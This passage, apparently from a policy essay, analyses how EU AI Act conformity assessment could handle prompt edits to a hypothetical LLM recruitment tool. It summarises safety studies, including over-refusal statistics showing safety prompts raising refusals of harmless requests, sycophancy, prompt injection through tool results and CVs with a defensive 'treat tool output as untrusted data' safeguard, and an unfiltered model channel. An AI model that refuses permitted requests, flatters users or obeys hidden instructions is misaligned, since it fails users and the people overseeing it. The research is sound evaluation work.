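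The FDA's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also explains when a modification still requires a new submission. An earlier edition, which the FDA published under the same title in December 2024, describes the same three parts in detail.

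In the first part, the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance it expects. The agency wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same population, accepting images from another make of scanner, and moving to updated cloud infrastructure. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make updates, whether they will be automatic, and whether they will be the same for all devices or differ by hospital. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

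The second part, the modification protocol, covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates. For each change, the manufacturer commits in advance to a study design, metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, and compares the modified device with both the original version and the most recent one. If the device fails for a reason related to the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and abandon the change. The third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of the changes and how the tests control those risks.

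In the FDA's view, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to change an authorised plan. It probably also needs one to make a significant change outside the plan, or to make a planned change by a method other than the one in the plan. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell.

Under this arrangement, the manufacturer tests each new version before releasing it, so nobody needs a theory of how a device behaves between two tested points. The FDA bases its approval on the planned changes being narrow and on tests that would catch a bad change. The same reasoning can apply to a language model. The CV tool's maker could fix a set of test CVs, set limits for accuracy and for differences between groups, and run every edited template against them. If it edited ten templates every week, it would need 520 runs a year, which a computer can handle. The company would also have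 to renew the test CVs so that its editors didn't just learn to pass the tests.

It is less clear whether the FDA would accept a plan that permitted many different prompt edits, because a reviewer can't predict the changes from "improve the wording" as they could from "retrain on 5,000 more scans from the same hospitals". The agency is still working out its approach to generative AI, and said when it published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 that such devices may bring unique risks (FDA (2026)). The paper is not even draft guidance and contains 26 questions, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) describes its main idea as a competency assessment, loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmarks first and clinical confirmation afterwards. The paper also suggests a file in which a model's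 developer could give the agency information about the model. That file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials (2026)). *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

### A declared range for the CV tool

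With these precedents in mind, the company could declare the following range. It is invented, and a real one would run to many pages.

| Layer | Fixed | Permitted | Needs a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One version, identified by a checksum of its weights | Nothing | Another version or any fine-tuning |
| System prompt | The wording of the ten templates | For each vacancy, three criteria from a list of 20, each marked essential or desirable | Free text from employers, new job families, rewritten templates |
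| Guardrail stack | Removal of names, photographs and birth dates; block on explanations that mention religion or pregnancy | The three existing settings | Removing or replacing a filter |
| Tools | Read-only access | No tools, personnel records, or web search | Email or any new connection |
| Sampling settings | All settings except temperature | *T* close to zero or *T* = 0.7 | Any other temperature |
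| Precision | The method of quantization | 16 or 8 bits | 4 bits or fewer |
| Inference engine | The listed versions of vLLM and SGLang | Either engine; security patches, once they pass the standard tests | Another engine |
| Use | Ranking of outside applicants, with a recruiter's review of every shortlist | Any advertised post in the ten job families | Promotion decisions or automatic rejection |

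The company has left email and 4-bit precision out of the range, though it used to sell both. Email lets the tool act on its own rankings, and 4-bit precision might make the rankings worse, so including either would require evidence that the company doesn't yet have. Without them the range contains 10 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 720 combinations, half the original number.

The criteria menu adds far more configurations. An employer can choose three of the 20 items in 1,140 ways and mark them in 8 ways, which gives 9,120 settings for each combination and a total of about 6.6 million configurations. A closed menu makes the range finite and easy to describe, but nobody is going to test every configuration in it.

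The declaration also needs limits on results. The company might promise at least 85% agreement with expert recruiters in every job family, and a difference of at most three percentage points between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified applicants with and without career breaks. Without such figures, an assessor could confirm that a configuration is within the range, but not that it performs as declared.

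The fixed wording of the templates will bother the company most, because its engineers edit the templates every week. The company could add a change plan, modeled on the FDA's, that allows a few narrow kinds of edit, such as clearer descriptions of a qualification, and sets tests and pass marks for each. The plan would not cover edits that change the ranking criteria.

The engineers will also want to try forbidden changes on real applicants, for example by sending one in ten vacancies to a new template and comparing the results. Schnurr points out that such a comparison in a live product may count as deploying a modified system, in which case the company would need the new assessment first. Article 60 of the Act provides another way to test high-risk systems, but it requires a test plan, registration, oversight by the authorities and the informed consent of the people concerned. For most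 template edits, it will be easier to test on old CVs in a laboratory.

### When a provider declares too much

The main objection to the third view is that a provider chooses its own limits and has an incentive to make them wide. A wide range lets it sell more options and spares its customers from becoming providers. At the extreme, the company could declare "any prompt suitable for recruitment", test a handful of prompts, and never again have a change treated as a substantial modification.

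In all four precedents, an outsider can refuse approval. An approval authority can reject a vehicle family, a notified body chooses which files to read, an independent assessor reviews the railway's safety case, and the FDA can authorise a device while making the manufacturer withdraw its plan. The maker of the CV tool assesses itself, so it would draw up the range, select the tests and approve the results. Unless a market surveillance authority later looks at the file, the limits on the range have to come from rules that leave the company little choice.

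One such rule would make the testing burden grow with the range. The FDA accepts this principle when it observes that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of modifications. How much the burden grows depends on what the rule requires. If every permitted value had to appear in at least one test, ten tests, one for each template, could cover all 720 combinations. Adding a third inference engine would raise the number of combinations to 1,080 without requiring more tests, because some of the ten tests could use the new engine instead of an old one. If each new value had to pass with all ten templates, the third engine would require ten more tests, and the company would ask whether any customer needed it.

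The car rules suggest a limit on how much results may vary. A carmaker can't put vehicles with very different emissions into one family, even if their results line up neatly. Similarly, if accuracy among the tested configurations of the CV tool differed by more than five points, the company would have to split the range and support each half with separate evidence. This limit has the advantage of being based on measured behaviour, and it would penalise a range that mixed a reliable nursing template with an erratic accounting one. A company could still evade it by testing only configurations it expected to agree, so at least some of them should be chosen by someone else or at random.

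Free text needs a separate limit, because a single free-text field makes the range of configurations unlimited. The strictest rule, shown in the table, bans free text and offers a menu instead. Some employers will find 20 criteria too few and will look for a product that lets them type their own. As a compromise, the tool could accept a short text, run it automatically against the standard test CVs, and activate it only if the results stayed within the declared limits. Every active configuration would then have been tested, though this would delay each vacancy somewhat. The test would catch a crude instruction, such as one to prefer recent graduates, more reliably than a subtle one that matters only for applicants unlike those in the test set.

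Finally, the company would have to repeat its tests on fixed dates, even if it had changed nothing. Under medical device practice, the minimum would be two templates a year, enough to cover all ten within five years, but a provider that can rerun its tests overnight has no good reason to wait that long. Comparing each version with the assessed baseline as well as with its predecessor, as the FDA recommends, would also reveal the slow drift that worries Schnurr.

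A retest rule has to specify in advance which combinations are withdrawn or suspended after a failure. If the warehouse template fails at 8-bit precision, the company will want to withdraw only the 36 combinations that share both features. But the fault might lie in the template, which is used in 72 combinations, or in the 8-bit version of the model, used in 360. A cautious rule would suspend all 396 combinations that have either feature until the company found the cause. That would be expensive, so the company would have a reason to declare only the range it understood.

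## Fourth view: certify the provider's control of changes

A company that edits its prompts every week will keep reaching the limits of any range it declares. Supporters of the fourth view would therefore have an assessor examine the company rather than list acceptable configurations. The assessor would check how the company tests changes, who approves them, what records it keeps and how it monitors the results. The assessment would cover any configuration that had gone through those steps.

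### The case for assessing the procedure

Suppose an outside assessment of one version of the CV tool takes six weeks, and the company releases one prompt edit a week. By the time the certificate arrives, the product has changed six times. But the company might revise its procedure for approving edits only once or twice a year, so an assessor would have time to examine that procedure properly, and the findings would stay current for longer.

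An approved procedure can also cover changes that nobody could have listed in advance. If someone discovers a new way to hide instructions in a CV, the company has to respond within days. Its fix might void an exact certificate or fall outside a declared range. On the fourth view, the company can release the fix once it has passed the usual tests. The FDA's change plans are similar but cover only the changes they name, whereas this approval would cover any change within the intended purpose.

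### What Article 17 requires

Every provider of a high-risk system needs a QMS, whether or not a notified body is involved. Article 17, in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, lists thirteen aspects that the provider must set out in written policies, procedures and instructions. Five of them bear directly on prompt edits:

- procedures for managing modifications to the system
- tests and validation before, during and after development, and how often the provider carries them out
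- a system for monitoring the product after sale
- record-keeping
- an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff

The rest cover design, quality control, technical specifications, data, risk management, incident reports, communication with authorities and others, and resources.

The article requires these procedures but sets no criteria for passing, such as a minimum number of test CVs or a rule on whether the person who wrote an edit may also approve it. The provider may scale its QMS to its size, as long as it keeps the "degree of rigour" needed for compliance. An auditor who thought ten test CVs too few would have to base the objection on that phrase.

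The European Parliament and Council now let small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises meet some elements of the QMS in a simplified way, which only microenterprises could do before. The Commission has to write guidelines on which elements these firms can simplify without lowering the level of protection. Many makers of recruitment software are probably small enough to qualify, so those guidelines could determine how strong their change control is as evidence.

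### Two approvals and a return visit

Annex VII combines the fourth view with a product check. A provider with an approved quality management system still needs the notified body to approve each AI system's technical documentation before it can sell that system.

During the surveillance that follows, the provider must let the auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems. It must also tell the notified body about any intended change to the QMS itself, such as a plan to drop the bias test from the prompt procedure. But the annex sets no interval for the "periodic" audits, and it makes further tests of the system optional, so a notified body could comply by only reading files at every visit.

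### Why an inspection of the product is not enough

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, examined whether the Act's procedures suit AI. All four work for the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of certifiers, though the views are their own. They mapped the procedures in the Act and in the Annex I product laws to the products that may use them. Most of those laws draw on eight standard modules, A to H, from a 2008 EU decision. The main differences are these:

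| Module | What the outside body examines | Does it audit the QMS? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing; the manufacturer controls its own production | No |
| B with C | A representative type; the manufacturer then ensures that later units match it | No |
| G | Each individual unit | No |
| H | The manufacturer's quality system | Yes |
| H1 | The quality system and the product's design | Yes |

Module H is the closest precedent for the fourth view, and EU law allows it for some machinery, boats and radio equipment. Annex VII largely mirrors H1, which Jacobs and colleagues found only in the product laws on lifts and cableways.

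Supporters of this view consider a single inspection of an AI product inconclusive, because a system that continues to learn may get worse afterwards and an opaque system may behave in ways that the inspection couldn't predict. The assessor therefore needs to know how the organisation handles changed behaviour and unforeseen events. The assessor also has to come back, because it takes time to see whether the organisation follows its own procedures. The CV tool doesn't learn, but it is opaque, and its makers change it every week.

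For this reason, the four criticise Annex VI, under which the provider checks its QMS and its monitoring system once. The provider's duties under Article 17 continue, but Annex VI has no equivalent of the notified body's surveillance. The Commission could change this without new legislation. Article 43(6) lets it apply Annex VII "or parts thereof" to recruitment tools and most other Annex III systems, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The Commission could, for instance, add only the periodic audits.

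Jacobs and colleagues, however, conclude that an adequate assessment must cover both the organisation and the system, so they don't endorse the fourth view in its pure form. The European association of accreditation bodies takes a similar position on who may carry out assessments. For Annex VII, it prefers the standard for product certifiers to the one for management-system auditors, because the annex involves more than a QMS audit. Where it accepts management-system auditors under Module H, it requires them to have product knowledge too. That seems right for language models, since an auditor who has never tested one can confirm that a bias test took place but can't judge whether the test was any good.

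### What the 2026 amendment enacted

For Annex I products, the original Article 43(3) required a review of the technical documentation but no audit of the QMS, unless the product's own law required one. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal added the audit but deleted the sentence that applied the documentation review and the notified body's testing powers. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would create the opposite weakness. Under Module H, a notified body could have approved the organisation without testing or inspecting the AI system.

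The final regulation avoids this. The European Parliament and Council added the QMS assessment and the later surveillance but kept the documentation review, the power to demand or carry out tests, and access to the model where necessary. The regulation dates from 8 July 2026, nine days before the article came out, so the warning describes a proposal that never became law. BSI (2026), a standards and certification group, said in a webinar that month that the assessment of Annex I systems would include verifying models and datasets, alongside the QMS and the documentation.

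Two weaknesses remain. The notified body can accept the provider's own test reports without running any tests itself. When a manufacturer avoids third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards, the amended article doesn't specify who would carry out the surveillance, which Annex VII assigns to a notified body.

### The European standard

Providers now have a standard to build their QMS on. The European standards bodies circulated a draft, prEN 18286, in October 2025 and adopted the final version on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Commission published its reference in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October. A provider that follows the standard can therefore presume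 that it meets the legal obligations the standard covers. Those obligations concern the management system, so the presumption doesn't cover how well the accounting template ranks accountants.

The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has a clause of about two pages headed "Changes to AI systems", between those on the supply chain and post-market monitoring. A later clause, "Planning of changes", follows those on review and improvement and probably concerns changes to the QMS itself. No heading mentions configurations or prompts. The wording may be general because the draft was meant for providers of every size and a broad range of AI systems. A provider would benefit from stating in its own procedure that a one-line prompt edit counts as a change.

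BSI presents certification against EN 18286 as one possible way to gain the presumption. Internal control doesn't require the maker of the CV tool to get an outside opinion on its change control, but the maker could get one by buying such an audit.

### Auditors for six US companies

The United States has begun a voluntary scheme that also applies to organisations. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should audit against. Like a QMS approval, these steps would not by themselves certify any particular model or configuration.

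### When a sound procedure approves a bad edit

The main objection to the fourth view is that a company can follow a good procedure and still release a harmful configuration. Suppose its staff propose 50 prompt edits in a year, five of which would disadvantage some group of applicants, and the tests have a 90% chance of catching each harmful edit. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The auditor would still find every form complete and every approval genuine.

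There is also little evidence of how far good procedures lead to good systems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a method for outside assessors to examine both procedures and systems. It includes interview questions for everyone from managers to affected people, and a matrix for grading the process and its results. They tried it on a tool that tags business documents and another that helps a public agency allocate housing, and interviewed six experts. The early results were favourable, but the method isn't designed to show that a better process causes better outcomes. Kim and colleagues assume that it does, as is widely accepted, and say that proof would take long-term studies across several fields. They assess both process and outcomes because they regard each as an incomplete signal of quality.

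Defenders of the fourth view reply that surveillance and spot tests will catch what the procedure misses. How well this works depends on what the auditor tests. If one of 50 released edits is harmful and the auditor examines ten at random, the chance of picking the harmful one is only 20%. Testing the ten current templates would be better, because each contains all the edits still in force. The auditor should also use different test CVs from the company's. If the company's set has no applicants with career breaks, repeating its tests won't show whether an edit harms them.

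An auditor can also test the procedure by submitting edits with known faults and counting how many the company approves. If it approves none of 29 faulty edits, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence, by the formula Srivastava uses, that the procedure misses fewer than one in ten. The planted faults would have to be as subtle as real ones, which is hard to arrange. A procedure that passed this test could also still miss just under one in ten, which is roughly the rate that produced the 41% above.

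Even with good surveillance, auditors find problems late. If a harmful edit goes live in February and the auditor comes in November, employers will have relied on the rankings for nine months. The delay is serious in recruitment, where a rejected applicant rarely learns the reason. But the company has its own motive to test carefully because, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, a CE marking doesn't protect it from product liability.

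The reply is much weaker for the CV tool, because internal control doesn't require any outsider to carry out the surveillance that the reply depends on. A market surveillance authority may ask for documents and logs, but neither the company nor applicants can count on it to do so. For most Annex III products, the fourth view would therefore currently mean that a company approves its own procedure. It becomes a reasonable basis for certification only if someone else regularly checks the procedure and runs the product as part of the check.

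### The records of 50 prompt edits

Suppose the CV company has made 50 prompt edits since January, and an auditor it hired arrives in December. The Act has no checklist for the auditor, but Article 17 and the documentation rules imply most of the following.

| Record | What the auditor would look for |
|---|---|
| Change procedure | The version in force at each edit, with pass marks set before the tests |
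| Change register | Old and new wording, author, date and reason, including for rejected proposals |
| Legal assessment | Why the company did or didn't treat each edit as a substantial modification |
| Test reports | Accuracy and differences between groups, compared with the previous version and the assessed one |
| Approvals | Who approved the edit, and whether that person also wrote it |
| Release records | When each edit reached customers, and when the company reversed any |
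| Monitoring | Shortlisting rates and complaints after release, and the company's response |
| Technical documentation | An updated description of the relevant changes |

The auditor would start by comparing the number of versions in the release records with the number of edits in the register. If the records show 53 versions and the register lists 50 edits, three changes may have bypassed the procedure, and the auditor should examine those first.

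The next question is which edits needed full tests. Perhaps 31 changed spelling or layout and 19 changed how a template describes or weighs the criteria. The European Commission's *Recital 128* refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, while the definition in Article 3(23) requires that compliance "is affected". A cautious company would fully test every edit that fits the recital's wording, then apply the definition to the results to decide whether it needs a new assessment. The auditor should still test a few of the 31, because the company judged them harmless only by reading them.

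The auditor would then follow several edits from proposal to release and interview the people involved, ideally asking an approver which result would have led them to reject an edit. If the company approved all 50 edits, its staff may write good prompts, but the auditor has no evidence that the procedure can stop a bad one. A few rejected proposals, with the failed tests attached, would be more reassuring.

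Some of the evidence may be gone by December. The company must keep its QMS and technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the minimum for automatic logs is six months. If it spread the edits evenly over the year, the logs from about half of them could already have been deleted. Article 19 requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which could justify a longer one. But the logs contain applicants' personal data, and data protection law may limit how long the company can keep them. It could instead store monthly shortlisting rates for each template and group, without names. Those figures might reveal that an edit in March had hurt returning parents, though the company could no longer tell which of them the system had ranked too low.

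## Do test results carry over between configurations?

The first view relies on test results carrying over from one configuration to another, and the second assumes they don't until somebody has tested this. The other two views depend on knowing where results hold, because that determines how wide a range a provider can declare and which tests it can skip after an edit.

For most layers of a configuration, researchers have measured whether test results carry over when that layer changes, mainly by checking whether models refuse harmful requests. None of their experiments involved ranking job applicants, so applying the findings to the CV tool takes some guesswork.

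### Three senses of transfer

Transfer can mean that a system gets the same score in both configurations, that several systems keep the same ranking, or that each system stays on the same side of a pass mark. Suppose, using invented figures, that three CV-ranking products must agree with expert recruiters at least 85% of the time, the limit in the declared range above.

| Product | Agreement at 16 bits | Agreement at 4 bits | Change in points |
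|---|---|---|---|
| The CV tool | 94% | 89% | −5 |
| Rival A | 92% | 91% | −1 |
| Rival B | 86% | 84% | −2 |

The CV tool's pass carries over, but its score drops by five points and it loses first place to Rival A. Rival B loses only two points and stays third, but it now fails.

A system that passes in one configuration will also pass in another if its score falls by no more than its margin above the pass mark. That margin is nine points for the CV tool and one point for Rival B. An assessor who knows that changing the precision never lowers a score by more than six points can pass the CV tool at 4 bits without knowing its exact score there. An employer choosing between products also needs to know how they rank.

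The AI Act doesn't set numerical pass marks, so a provider that wants to argue this way has to set its own and defend them.

### System prompts

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. Separate kinds instructed the model to refuse unsafe requests, to answer directly where possible, or to ask a question when the user's intent was unclear. Each kind had three levels of clarity, from a vague priority to explicit rules with a fallback for doubtful cases, and three wordings. To measure refusals, they gave ten of the models 850 requests, some harmful and some that only sounded harmful. Three expensive frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, got 28 to 30 requests each.

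A model may refuse more harmful requests because it recognises them better or because it refuses more of everything. To separate the two, Gupta and Tanwisuth used signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

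*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d*′ means that the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower *c* means that it refuses more readily.

The prompts mostly changed *c*. It averaged 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it was higher with the former for all 13 models. Prompt type accounted for 29% of the variation in *c* that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in *d*′. Making the prompts clearer lowered *c* from 0.506 to 0.363 and had no significant effect on *d*′.

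With *d*′ at its average of about 2.37, a model with these values of *c* would refuse 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones under an answering prompt, and 81% and 7% under a refusing prompt. If passing required refusing 80% of unsafe requests, the model would fail with the first prompt and pass with the second, although its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones would be the same with both.

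So a refusal rate doesn't carry over between prompts with different priorities, while the ability to separate safe from unsafe requests largely does. Something similar might be true of shortlisting, where *H* would be the share of qualified applicants that the CV tool shortlists and *F* the share of unqualified ones. A prompt edit might lower both *H* and *F* without making the tool better at telling the two groups apart. The company could then check the new threshold with a fairly small test, but it would first have to show that *d*′ is stable across prompt edits for its own task.

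There are also reasons for caution about the refusal results. *d*′ did vary somewhat, from 2.25 with prompts that demanded evidence to 2.46 with the answering prompts, and the direction of the differences depended on the model. A small language model classified the responses, and a human rater agreed with only 72 of 105 final labels. Each test prompt had a single priority, whereas a deployed prompt may contain dozens of instructions.

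Gupta and Tanwisuth note that the 2024 paper introducing XSTest, one of their test sets, had already found that safety prompts can increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process images. The study tested four models without a safety prompt and with two versions of a safety prompt. The prompts brought limited and inconsistent gains on harmful requests, and one model, Qwen3-VL, ended up refusing 43.7% of the harmless requests in one test.

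Some results hold when the system prompt changes. *PersistBench* (2026) tests how models use stored memories about a user. Its main experiments used a system prompt modelled on ChatGPT's, and a follow-up on 50 cases replaced it with prompts in the style of Claude's and Gemini's. Scores changed slightly, in no consistent direction. In one category, GPT-5.2 scored 0.58 with all three prompts, and two other models stayed at 1.00, the maximum. All three prompts described a general assistant, so they differed more in wording and style than in purpose.

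Together, these studies suggest that the instructions in an edit matter more than the amount of text it changes. None of them varied prompt length or language in isolation, so a provider that translates its templates into Polish can't infer much from them.

### Guardrails

For guardrails, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) made an unusually direct comparison in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*. They ran one small model, Qwen3-8B, as an agent through 24 scenarios, looked at why it failed, and designed two safeguards based on those failures. One marks everything a tool returns as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. The other stops risky actions, such as sending a message, as if they were waiting for human approval.

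They then applied both safeguards, without any adjustment, to 13 other systems from seven model families. Each system went through 100 scenarios with five simulated tools. Every scenario *s* had a severity *r*(*s*) from 1 to 5, and the failure score was

Σ *r*(*s*) over failed scenarios ÷ Σ *r*(*s*) over all scenarios,

so zero is perfect. The table gives five of the 13 systems.

| System | Score without safeguards | Score with safeguards | Rank without | Rank with |
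|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.153 | 0.022 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.216 | 0.000 | 2 | joint 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.462 | 0.443 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.481 | 0.000 | 11 | joint 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.486 | 0.205 | 12 | 11 |

All 13 systems improved, so the finding that these safeguards help carried over from one small model to many larger ones, but the size of the improvement did not. GPT-oss-120B rose from eleventh place to joint first, while Qwen3-32B barely improved and fell to last place. With a hypothetical pass mark of 0.25, two systems would have passed without the safeguards and 11 with them.

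Qi and colleagues can explain the exception. Qwen3-32B already resisted instructions hidden in documents. It failed mostly when users directly asked it to disclose confidential data or to discriminate, which marking tool results doesn't address. A provider could have predicted this by knowing why its own model failed, but not just from how well the safeguards had worked elsewhere. The verification prompt that Vishwarupe and colleagues tested also worked on one model but not on another.

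The experiment was small, with 14 to 26 scenarios for each property, and ran in simulation. In the trial on Qwen3-8B, an attempt at a forbidden action counted as a failure even if the approval step blocked it. If the same rule applied to the 13 systems, Qwen3-32B might do less harm in practice than its score suggests.

A public dispute about guardrails arose before the US midterm elections in November 2026. The Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put voters' questions to seven chatbots. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the results, which NPR reported. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

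Anthropic objected that the testers had partly used its API, the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had checked Claude's answers both through the API and on the web and found them comparable.

Anthropic and the testers could both be right. The API might lack a safeguard against political persuasion, for example, without this affecting answers about registration deadlines. The testers' reply is more relevant because they compared the configurations, while Anthropic only pointed out that they might differ. But Bot Mutiny gives no sample size or error rates for the comparison, so it is unclear whether "comparable" means the same answers, similar error rates or something looser. Anthropic also said that it had recently changed the default instructions on its website to improve responses to requests for voting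 advice. If it did so after the comparison, the testers compared the API with a web configuration that no longer exists.

The maker of the CV tool could avoid such an argument by running its tests through the interface that employers use. It should also check that the filters are on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap in filtering of about 11 months that came to light in Anthropic's own risk report. The case shows that a developer can run a model without its usual guardrails in one channel for a long time, though it doesn't show how the missing filters changed the answers.

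### Tools and agent scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models given the same questions in four setups, one direct and three with scaffolds. The questions tested for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and appropriate refusal. In the direct setup, the model just answered. In the second, ReAct, it could reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search and a notepad. In the third, a second run of the same model acted as a critic and reviewed the first answer. The fourth, map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and combined the results.

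On average, 75.9% of answers were safe in the direct setup, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences from the direct setup were within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating setups as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the figure to 68.6%. The table gives the percentage of safe answers for the five models that took all four tests, calculated from the reported changes.

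| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 66.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 55.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 |

Suppose the pass mark is 70%. In the direct setup, every model passes except Llama 4. With ReAct, all five verdicts stay the same. With the critic, GPT-5.2 and Mistral fail and Llama 4 passes, so three of the five verdicts change, although the average across all the models changes by less than a point. Similar averages are therefore weak evidence that any one product performs the same in both setups.

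The ranking is only partly stable. Opus 4.6 comes first in all four setups, but with map-reduce its lead shrinks from 11.8 points to 1.8, and Llama 4 moves from last to second. The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, has results for only three of the four tests. Its score stays within 2.3 points of the direct result in every setup, so results carry over well for at least one model.

The averages also don't show that models' scores on the same test can move in opposite directions. With map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4. Gringras estimates the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, and advises against basing release decisions on such a score.

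The critic's effect on answers to bias questions is probably the most relevant finding for recruitment. Some of the questions left out the information needed to answer them, so the right answer was "unknown". On those, the critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. On questions where the passage contained the answer, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. In another experiment with 300 bias questions per model, the strongest instructions to look for bias reduced accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral. If a company added a bias reviewer to its CV tool, the tool might become less likely to distinguish between applicants, even where their qualifications clearly differed.

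None of this evidence covers the tools that the company sells. Gringras's models had no access to the web, personnel records or email, and Qi and colleagues gave every system the same five tools. Neither experiment measures what happens when a provider tests a product without web search and then adds it.

### When the scoring changes too

Part of the drop with map-reduce came from the test itself. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and splitting them up removed the answer options from most of the parts. When Gringras put the options back on 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, but Llama 4 recovered nothing.

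Even without a scaffold, test results depend on the form of the question. Models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7% of the time when they chose from a list and 53.3% when they answered freely. Of the five models, GPT-5.2 ranked first when choosing from a list, and Opus 4.6 ranked first when answering freely. The two versions also used different scoring methods, so some of the gap may come from the scoring.

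Changing the scorer alone can produce large differences in test results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used one language model as a judge and gave it 12 versions of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an effect that the experimenters had predicted. It appeared when a model judged the agents' work but disappeared when they checked the work against the correct results.

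For this reason, different scores from two laboratories don't show that two configurations differ unless both laboratories used the same questions and the same scorer. The company should also rescore its old results whenever it changes the judge. Otherwise it might withdraw a sound template, or keep a bad one, because of a change to one sentence in the judge's instructions.

### Sampling settings

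There is less evidence on sampling, partly because researchers often remove it from their experiments. Gringras set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, likewise always selected the most probable token. With that setting, repeating 100 prompts on the same weights and software reproduced the text exactly in both models checked. Random sampling changed whether many individual answers counted as harmful, and it did so more often than 4-bit quantization. Kaya also cites studies by Larsen (2025) and by Prasad and Pal (2026) in which safety verdicts changed with the temperature or the random seed.

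Changes in single answers can cancel out, leaving the overall rate as it was. But a bias measurement may change a lot. Suppose the CV tool has to choose between two equally qualified applicants, and the score for the one without a career break is higher by 0.2. Near temperature zero, the tool always chooses that applicant. At *T* = 0.7, the probability is

exp(0.2/0.7) ÷ [1 + exp(0.2/0.7)] ≈ 57%.

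Over many such pairs, the gap in selection rates shrinks from 100 percentage points to about 14. If the two applicants are equally qualified, accuracy doesn't change. This example uses an invented score and compares applicants in pairs, while a real tool ranks whole lists. It is still a good reason to repeat bias tests at both of the company's temperatures, even if accuracy results carry over.

### Quantization

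Researchers have studied numerical precision more closely, and moving from 16 to 8 bits usually makes little difference to overall rates. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on 562 harmful requests. The 8-bit versions differed from the originals by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of six models and various formats. In a widely used family of formats, versions with roughly 5 to 8 bits per weight kept their refusal rates within three points of the original. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) broadly recommends 8-bit versions for medical use.

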